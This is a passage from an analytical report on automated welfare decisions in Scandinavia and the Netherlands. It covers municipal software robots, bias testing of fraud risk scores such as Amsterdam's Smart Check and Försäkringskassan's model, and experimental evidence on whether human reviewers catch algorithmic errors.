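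A caseworker who misunderstands a rule affects only the people whose cases they handle, and a colleague may notice that similar cases had different outcomes. Software applies the same misunderstanding to everyone, so there is no such difference to notice. Copenhagen's citizens' adviser (Borgerrådgiveren), whose office handles complaints about the municipality and can start its own investigations, worried about this problem.

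Borgerrådgiveren's *Retssikkerhed ved udvikling og brug af robotter i sagsbehandlingen* (2024) begins with an August 2022 list of 82 software robots and 7 artificial intelligence systems. One type of robot worked out whether an unemployed person was entitled to holiday and how many days were left. The citizens' adviser asked all seven city administrations how they protected residents' rights when they developed these systems. Most referred to shared guidelines, which covered data protection but hardly mentioned the rest of administrative law.

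In their comments on the draft report, the administrations argued that not every robot uses algorithms and that this affects which laws apply. The adviser replied that all software consists of instructions and that administrative law applies regardless of the technology used. The administrations' misunderstanding contributed to the report's "serious concern" about residents' rights, because a team that thinks the law does not cover its robot has little reason to build the law's requirements into it.

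The report identifies a risk but documents no harm. Borgerrådgiveren, the citizens' adviser, did not test any of the robots, nearly all of which prepared material for a caseworker who made the decision. The administrations also pointed out that the list was out of date and that their AI experts included lawyers. However, the city's own guidelines required a checklist that recommends involving the adviser early, and nobody had done so.

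A second investigation looked in detail at the municipal benefits system KY. It started because a resident had received a letter from KY with the word "ydelsesart" ("type of benefit") where the name of the benefit should have been. A field in the template had not been filled in. The template was national, so the same fault could occur in other municipalities.

Of the 200 letters in KY, 169 were part of an automated process. The adviser wanted to know which of them were decisions, because a decision requires the authority to hear the person, give reasons and explain how to appeal. The employment administration kept changing its answer. In September 2023 it said that monthly payment notices were fully automated decisions. A year later it said this was true only of notices about a wage subsidy for people with reduced working capacity. It also listed six letters with automatic decisions, but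 staff edited three of these before KY sent them. One of those three was the letter that had started the investigation. The administration said this letter was not a decision and that its instructions on how to complain were a mistake.

Borgerrådgiveren's *Egen drift-undersøgelse af Beskæftigelses- og Integrationsforvaltningens anvendelse af automatiserede afgørelser mv* (2025), the letter that closed the case in April, calls it regrettable that the administration understood its own letters only after the adviser had asked about them. An outside supplier had delivered KY, but the municipality remained responsible for its legality. The supplier planned to replace the faulty wording with "your help" and similar phrases. The adviser recommended naming the actual benefit, because people who receive several would still not know which one the letter meant. The adviser also told the administration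 to check its letters regularly for errors. The closing letter does not estimate how many residents received faulty letters.

The adviser also recommended that the administration ask the Danish data protection authority whether its fully automated decisions had a sufficient legal basis. The same question had arisen in Sweden over Trelleborg's robot.

### Speed, consistency and correction in bulk

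Despite these failures, there are good reasons to automate fixed rules. The Swedish National Audit Office examined parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits, and found that people got decisions faster. Administrative costs fell in all three areas, though the auditors could attribute the saving to automation only for parental benefit. Every case went through the same automatic checks, and staff handled the cases left to them more uniformly. The agencies called translating legislation into code a critical factor in making correct decisions.

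Finding errors quickly can also protect people from debt. The Dutch tax office often discovered errors long after parents had spent the money, whereas Nav's monthly checks caught most overpayments within the year. If Nav had given recipients two weeks to object before each reduction, most would still have avoided a large bill. The delay would have created some extra work for Nav and made the later reductions slightly larger.

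The strongest argument for automation may be that an authority can find and correct a systematic error in bulk. The Danish property tax robot worked under its own user number, so the agency could tell which tasks it had completed. The agency stopped the robot after about two weeks, when it had handled 757 properties. For 33 of them, the compensation offer had been too low. If dozens of caseworkers had made the same mistake over several years, the agency would have had to search for it file by file.

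Even so, the owners had to wait for parliament to amend the law, which allowed the agency to withdraw an offer that was too high but not one that was too low. The amendment took effect in July 2025, and Folketingets Ombudsmand reports that the agency expected to send about 70 owners new decisions by the end of October, more than a year after the error.

The Swedish employment service has also improved the way it builds software. An internal audit in 2020 found that it had no common process for IT development, and the service introduced one the following year. *Arbetsförmedlingens systemutvecklingsprocess för kontrollen av arbetssökande* (2023), by the Swedish unemployment insurance inspectorate (IAF), concluded that the process, which includes legal review during development and checks afterwards, worked well overall for the systems that monitor jobseekers. It relied on documents, interviews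 and a staff survey, and did not measure how many decisions were correct. According to WAPES's *Arbetsförmedlingen receives best practice award from the International Social Security Association* (2022), the service's later automatic reviews of activity reports won an international award for better control without extra resources. However, those reviews select reports by risk, and the praise comes largely from the service's own account.

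Bulk correction also requires an accurate record of what people were told. JO's *Arbetsförmedlingen får mycket allvarlig kritik för myndighetens arbetssätt* (2026) describes how the service had produced two versions of the same decision since before 2000, a problem that remained in 2026. In an older system, the service stored one version internally and sent the jobseeker another, which could contain different information about conditions and payments. In one type of case in a newer system, it sent out both versions, one giving a new end date for a subsidised job and the other notifying the employer that the subsidy had ended.

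When the ombudsman asked for decisions, the service handed over the internal versions without saying so. As a result, the ombudsman had commented several times on information about benefits that differed from what jobseekers had received. The ombudsman expressed "very serious criticism" and sent the government a copy of its own decision. The service is moving its cases to the newer system but could not say when the practice would end.

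## Can testing make a welfare risk score fair?

Officials can check a rule-based system's conditions against the law, but a risk score is a prediction and will flag some innocent people. Its fairness depends on how many innocent people it flags and which groups they belong to, and an authority can find this out only by testing. The Dutch childcare benefits model went into use without statistical tests. Amsterdam tested its own model, Smart Check, before and during use, repaired it once and still abandoned it in 2023.

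### Fewer checks, better aimed

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every application for social assistance and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Its staff may summon applicants or visit them at home unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

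Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first selection. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) stresses that the plan was also meant to protect people from debt by finding mistakes before the city paid out. The city expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and to save €2.4 million.

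The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a contribution for each piece of information and adds them up, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. The model used 15 data points, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid proxies, which are characteristics that look neutral but are linked to a sensitive one, as a postcode can be to ethnic origin.

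An application that scored above 0.56 was flagged for investigation. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of the model, lists three human steps after a flag. One enforcement employee checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and someone in a different department made the decision.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city also admitted that the labels were subjective. If investigators had been stricter with one group, the model would have learned to score that group as riskier.

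### The first test and the repair

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

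Lighthouse Reports confirmed this pattern with its own tests. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, so small differences in the figures deserve little weight.

Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which authorities rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

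The developers repaired the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and being flagged. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

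The repair addressed only bias by nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

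### Why fairness measures conflict

The city also had to decide what "fair" meant, because a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. In this invented example, two groups differ only in how many of their members have made a wrongful claim.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful claims | 200 | 100 |
| Wrongful claims that the score flags | 120 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
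| Innocent people whom the score flags | 120 of 800 (15%) | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |

An official could call this score fair because it catches the same share of wrongful claims in both groups and a flag is equally reliable in both. But an innocent person in group A could object, because they are more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an innocent person in group B.

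Nobody can remove the conflict by programming more carefully, because it follows from how the quantities are related:

false positive rate = (wrongful claims ÷ innocent claims) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × share of wrongful claims caught

This gives a false positive rate of 200/800 × 1 × 0.6 = 15% for group A and 100/900 × 1 × 0.6 = 6.7% for group B. If the groups differ only in the first factor, their false positive rates must also differ. The only useful exception is a score that never flags an innocent person.

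Suppose the authority raises the threshold for group A until the score flags only 53 innocent people there, or 6.6%. The higher threshold also catches fewer wrongful claims, say 80 of the 200. Innocent people in the two groups are now about equally likely to be flagged. But 60% of flags are correct in group A and 50% in group B, and the score misses more wrongful claims in group A. The authority would also be judging people by different thresholds because of their group.

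Lighthouse Reports published four such measures for Amsterdam's first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of innocent people flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, where flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

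Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that wrongful investigations would fall equally on every group. It rejected the last measure as too focused on the model's efficiency. The choice was reasonable, but it didn't account for the different proportions of innocent people in each group. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data were innocent, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch. If the city had cut the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to exactly 13.7%, the model would still have flagged about 34% of innocent non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% of innocent Dutch ones.

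When groups differ, the measures of bias cannot all be equal across them at once. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together, so a conflict between measures does not justify using a poor one. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

### The pilot

The city then tried the repaired model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

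It failed on both of the city's main criteria. Investigations went up instead of down, and the share that found something hardly changed. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess investigations mainly to the threshold, which developers had set using data with far too many problem cases. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for part of it. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a difference that could well be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative gap would be much stronger evidence of bias. Investigators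 decided which flags counted as wrong, so a shift in their judgments could also have contributed.

The sources differ on how the pilot worked. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is correct, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers relies on figures from before the pilot.

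Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The team wanted about twelve more months of testing. This made statistical sense, but it would have meant investigating more real applicants on the basis of a score that might be biased. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

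The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still states that the model selects applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot had contradicted both statements.

### Tests that came too late

Rotterdam wrote a bias test for its welfare risk model but did not run it, as the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports. From 2017 to 2021 the city used the model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients. Each year it selected an average of 1,000 people with the highest scores for investigation. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The unused test was a script, supplied with the model's code, that checks whether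 particular groups are over-represented among the high scores.

Rotterdam's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned about the model in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie*. The report pointed to low literacy as a proxy that could bias the results. It found that the city had taken too few precautions and did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Rotterdam accepted all six recommendations and suspended the model that year.

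Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model. To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The women were 1.25 times as likely to be rated high risk. People with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to get that rating as people with good Dutch. When the journalists combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was over five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man.

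The city did not release the results of the investigations, so this experiment shows how the model treated people but not how often it was wrong. Other documents suggest that it performed poorly. The city's evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks found a breach of the rules in about 21% of cases, so if "accurate" means the share of checks that find a breach, roughly two thirds of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong. The developers used 12,707 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center, but only 52 of the people in the training data were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative set. Age was still the most important variable in the model, and young people scored higher.

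The city accepted the findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the variables four times before it gave up. It conceded that Dutch language skills were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have identified the biases before using the model, by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare. This is convincing for language skills, because people can see whom that variable will affect without outcome data.

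The problem is less obvious with the three criteria used by DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. Students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find those who only claimed to have moved out. From 2012 to 2023, it gave each student between 0 and 180 points based on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. DUO used fixed rules without machine learning, and the rules sound sensible, since a student registered two streets from the family home may well still live with their parents.

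Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, examined the scores of 214,599 students from 2014. DUO did not record students' origin, so the researchers used software that divides people into clusters and looks for those with unusually many high scores. They compared the clusters with grouped data on origin from the national statistics office.

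In the cluster with the highest share of high scores, DUO had rated 50% of students as high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In the lowest cluster, which consisted entirely of university students, the figures were 3% and 10%. The evidence of unequal treatment is the difference in migration background. The difference in scores alone proves little, because the software built the clusters from the same three characteristics that determine the score.

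As Holstege and colleagues acknowledge, DUO knew the true outcome for only the 3,179 students its staff had checked. The researchers could therefore measure who received high scores, but not how many innocent students in each group did. In 2024, without waiting for such figures, the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule had put one group at a disadvantage. The minister also announced €61 million in compensation. By then DUO had scored more than 350,000 students.

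### What a random sample adds

Sweden has the best evidence on people wrongly flagged, because its social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, checked some people at random as well as those its model selected. The model scored parents who claimed temporary parental benefit, which replaces income when they stay home with a sick child. In 2018 ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned the analysis.

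For three years the agency also refused journalists' requests for data, but the inspectorate gave the journalists the records behind its report. These covered 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which 5,082 were selected by the model and 1,047 were chosen at random. Lighthouse Reports used the random cases to estimate how common mistakes were in each group. The table gives the results as ratios, so 2 means twice as high as in the comparison group.

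| Group and comparison group | Chance of selection | Chance of selection without a mistake | Share of flags that found a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree and degree | 3.3 | 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | 3 | 1.09 |

For people with a foreign background, little education or a low income, the measures conflict as they do in the invented example. Innocent people in these groups were investigated more often, but flags against people in these groups were also correct more often. The agency could defend the model by choosing the measure in the last column.

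The choice of fairness measure cannot justify the difference in how the score treated women and men, because women fared worse on every measure. Innocent women were more likely than innocent men to be investigated, and flags against women were wrong more often. The random sample also showed that women did not make more mistakes than men.

The model selected only about one in 200 of the 977,730 applicants, so even a threefold difference left an innocent parent's chance of an investigation below 2%. The data are also old, and Lighthouse Reports could not see the model's inputs or examine combinations such as women with a foreign background.

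Försäkringskassan later designed its own fairness test, which is easy to pass. In the first step, a group fails if its share among the people the model selects is at least double or at most half its share in the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. A group that makes up 20% of the sample could make up 39% of those selected without triggering the second step. When Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed the first step, because their share had halved. They passed the second, so the agency could have kept using the model unchanged.

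The agency did not dispute the newsroom's analysis. It replied that being selected more often is no disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision, and that the model was more accurate than random selection. But the model found mistakes of any kind, and the agency defined fraud broadly. In its published estimates, it counted an application as intentional fraud if two or more days were wrong, without investigating the parent's intentions. By that definition, nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the share would have been just over 6%.

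Lighthouse Reports (2024) also found that the agency's data protection officer had questioned the system's legality in 2020. The agency kept using the model until the summer of 2025, after the data protection authority, IMY, opened an investigation. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case that November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because the agency no longer used it.

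A spokesperson told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that the agency had stopped using the model so it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it had no plans to resume because it now receives absence data from employers. Such data might have been a better tool from the start. An employer's record shows whether a parent was away from work on a given day, whereas a risk score only estimates how likely the parent is to have made a mistake.

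### Sixty models and few figures

In 2019, Udbetaling Danmark was using about 60 models to look for benefit fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024). A joint data unit combines public registers on residence, citizenship, place of birth, family, housing, income, health and education. The models use this information to list people for further investigation.

Amnesty concludes that the system has discriminatory effects and amounts to mass surveillance. It worked on its report between May 2022 and April 2024, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how it combined its own research with earlier reports. NNIT, a company that worked on the system, cited confidentiality when Amnesty asked about its contracts. *Udbetaling Danmark som digital forvaltning* (2024), an article in a Nordic journal of social law, reports gender discrimination in the models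 for checking child benefit and says outsiders have very limited access to the criteria.

Much of Amnesty's argument concerns the data the models use and the unequal treatment of migrants and refugees elsewhere in Danish law. These are good reasons for suspicion. A model that uses citizenship can easily select more foreigners, and one that looks for unusual households can select more families who live with relatives. But the size of any bias depends on how many innocent people in each group the models flag, and Amnesty itself criticises the lack of published statistics and technical audits. The evidence of discrimination is therefore weaker than in Sweden, partly because outsiders have had little access to the models.

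### The council that said no

In the autumn of 2021, before Amsterdam had tested Smart Check, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. After the council commented, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped age. The members still objected after two more meetings. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They argued that screening every application with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent.

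The city went ahead with the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved it. Elected city councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, after years of work on it.

Amsterdam stopped using its biased model quickly, which supports the view that oversight worked there. The model handled about 1,600 applications over a few months, while DUO used its criteria for more than ten years and Försäkringskassan its model for twelve. Amsterdam had decided in advance what to measure, measured it on real applicants and accepted the result. But most of the oversight, including the impact assessments and outside reviews, had not stopped the model, and the repaired version had passed its bias test. It failed only in live use, and even then the decision to stop depended on a politician, Groot Wassink, who later said he would have found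 it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias".

De Zwart instead concludes that the city used every recommended tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". The pilot does not prove this, because part of the failure came from a threshold that the developers could have changed, and a later version might have passed. But the Participation Council's main objection, to profiling every applicant in order to find a few wrongful claims, would have remained. Error rates help to measure the burden of that profiling but cannot determine whether the purpose justifies it.

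De Koning doubts the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. Research on recipients' views suggests that officials should be slow to dismiss such objections. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants could choose between a human decision after a wait of, for instance, eight weeks and a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection.

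Benefit recipients were more reluctant to accept the AI than other people. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human raised trust only slightly. The choices were hypothetical and concerned benefit decisions, not selection for fraud checks, and none of the participants were recruited as Dutch or Nordic recipients. The surveys still support asking recipients directly, because officials who have never needed benefits are likely to misjudge their views.

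Amsterdam did ask, but treated the answer as advice on the design. It would have done better to settle the council's question about proportionality before spending two more years on the model. If the city had then decided to continue, it would still have needed to test the model, since it learned only from the pilot that the repair had not lasted.

Stopping Smart Check did not make the selection fair either. Caseworkers again decide whom to investigate, although the city found in its own analysis that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, says that recipients have always considered the existing process discriminatory. De Zwart suggests that the city build an algorithm to find people who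 are entitled to assistance but have not applied. A wrong flag from such a system might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

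## Does a human reviewer catch the system's errors?

Försäkringskassan defended its risk model by saying that a human investigator makes the final decision, and Danish municipalities now rely on the same safeguard. A new legal basis lets them use AI in employment services to summarise cases, write case notes, profile people and suggest measures. KL's *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen* states that a human caseworker must always be involved. The deputy chair of the social workers' union has warned about the spread of AI in casework, according to Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026).

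Human review protects people only if officials notice the system's errors and correct more errors than they introduce. Researchers have tested this in experiments, mostly outside welfare offices.

### Following advice selectively

Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for automation bias in public administration. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, which suggests that they had no special trust in computers. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, cites the experiments among the evidence that people rely on AI selectively.

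The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and found neither pattern. The researchers' suggestion that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the scandal's effect from other differences between the civil servants and the earlier participants. Comparing the algorithm with an expert also cannot show whether people followed both too readily.

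An experiment with 124 police officers and a mock algorithm produced a similar result. The officers tended to trust the algorithm when it agreed with their own judgment, rather than following it blindly. A reviewer who does this will miss any mistake they would have made themselves.

Gaudeul and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human review on a larger scale. They had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums against the clock and play a game that measured whether they repaid money. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, among other things, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. A "fair" model used neither. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw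 the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

The experiment gave reviewers advantages that many officials lack. They could see how each characteristic had affected the grade, and the researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Reviewers with the generic model still followed it as often as the others followed the fair model. Neither group followed its model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

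This weak influence still changed whom participants favoured. Participants who decided alone preferred women, those with the fair model showed no gender preference, and those with the generic model preferred men. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants also made little use of the models' accuracy. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but on average they earned no more than people without a model.

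EU Policy Lab (2025), which presents the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination. The first claim is well supported, at least for hiring and lending. But none of the participants were recruited as benefits officials, and the sums at stake were a few euros.

Reviewers sometimes follow AI advice much more closely than the professionals in the Commission's experiment did. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment with résumés from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without AI, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI was severely biased, they chose the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time. The equal qualifications may explain the difference, because participants had no differences in merit to weigh against the recommendation,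 while the Commission's professionals could see differences in education and interview scores.

### Caseworkers with a language model

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. It also cites older research on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when their minds were busy with other things. A caseworker with a full waiting room faces similar demands on their attention.

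In the most relevant recent experiment, from the United States, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues measured how a chatbot's suggestions affected the accuracy of caseworkers at non-profit organisations (*LLMs in social services*, 2026). These caseworkers help people with food assistance and at least a dozen other programmes. According to *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a randomised trial of such a chatbot showed that it can help caseworkers answer factual questions when it is accurate.

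A related evaluation of a chatbot for caseworkers combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases, though staff tended to use it less over time. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that newer staff benefited most. Two of the six authors work for Nava, the company that built the chatbot, and the other four are at universities.

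These results are a good reason to give caseworkers such a tool, but they do not measure how well caseworkers review its suggestions. A caseworker who accepts every suggestion becomes exactly as accurate as the chatbot. If they used to get 50 questions in 100 right and the chatbot gets 70 right, they improve by 40% without catching a single error. Newer staff have the most to gain from good suggestions but probably also find it hardest to recognise bad ones.

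### Green's case against relying on review

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that requiring human review can do harm. He starts by observing that governments treat algorithms as acceptable if a human is involved. Of the 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents he examined, some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, others stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful". An authority can satisfy a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "approve", although the EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely on it heavily.

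His second premise is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. London police judged matches from a face recognition system correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and in some places they were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong advice. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

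Green acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score when they screen reports of child abuse and neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff there overrode many erroneous scores. The Dutch experiments are also evidence against a general tendency to obey computers. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will offend again, which nobody can verify at the time. Maja's caseworker can look at a letter to find out whether her housing benefit has stopped. The premise is therefore more convincing for risk scores than for benefit calculations.

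Green infers from this that human review gives politicians and the public false confidence, so they accept systems they would otherwise reject. His best example is a case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless unless it changes sentences, and if it does, it affects defendants in the way that worried the court.

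Försäkringskassan's defence of its model fits well with the premise that human review makes an authority complacent. Amsterdam does not fit, because the city tested its model and stopped it even though officials reviewed every flag. Green gives examples of such complacency but does not estimate how often review causes it.

The last premise is that review shifts the blame to people with little power. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false face recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

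*Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with preventing discrimination. On this view, an official who listens to the person affected and answers for the decision is worth having even if the official catches few errors. But this is true only if that official can explain the decision and change it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials did not know why the system had selected a file.

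Green would keep officials but wants an authority to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned review works, and get public approval before it starts. He would accept mostly or fully automated decisions where a trustworthy system applies rules that need little judgment. Sweden's child allowance fits that description. In the Danish newspaper column *Ingen vej udenom*, Nørgaard (2026) goes further and argues that the public sector will have to drop human involvement in much of its casework. Green's position is safer for benefits that depend on an individual assessment, such as Norwegian social assistance, because an official who only approves the system's output is no substitute for one who makes the assessment.

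### What useful review requires

The experiments suggest when review is likely to work, although none tested all the conditions together in a welfare office. First, the official needs reasons they can check. Participants in the Commission's experiment saw how much each characteristic had counted, and the biased model still influenced them. Maja's caseworker would learn little from a note that "income" had a strong effect, but if the note read "Housing benefit, 2,000 kroner, last updated in March", she would know which document to open.

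She also needs information that did not come from the system, in this case her own note that the benefit has stopped. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that child welfare practitioners on the research team saw value in language models that extract important signals and the course of a case from documents, particularly compared with models that produce a single risk prediction. Such a summary gives an official more to discuss than a number does, but it can leave out a letter that contradicts it, so the official must be able to read the file itself. The same paper warns that restrictive purchasing contracts can keep staff from finding out how a model works.

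Complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on a system, according to research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Green mentions a promising method in which officials make a preliminary decision before they see the system's advice. But doing so uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save, so a municipality that has already cut staff in expectation of those savings will find the method hard to adopt.

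Officials must also be free to disagree with the system. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the Commission's participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Some authorities require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, which makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. These requirements don't always prevent corrections, since Allegheny County has them and its staff still corrected many errors. An authority could reduce the imbalance by sometimes asking officials to justify following the advice.

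The participants also complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Without feedback, neither an official nor a manager can tell good review from bad. Green discusses European and British guidance warning that officials who agree with a system too often may not be reviewing it. But the number of overrides is a poor measure of how well they review. In this invented example, a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 benefit calculations, and two officials each review the whole set.

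| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations changed | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong calculations corrected | 40 | 10 |
| Correct calculations made wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Errors left after review | 30 | 90 |

Both officials look equally active, but B leaves almost twice as many errors as the system made alone. To see the difference, the municipality would need someone to work out the right answers from the original documents for a sample of cases, including ones where the official agreed with the system.

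### The passage in Glostrup's decision

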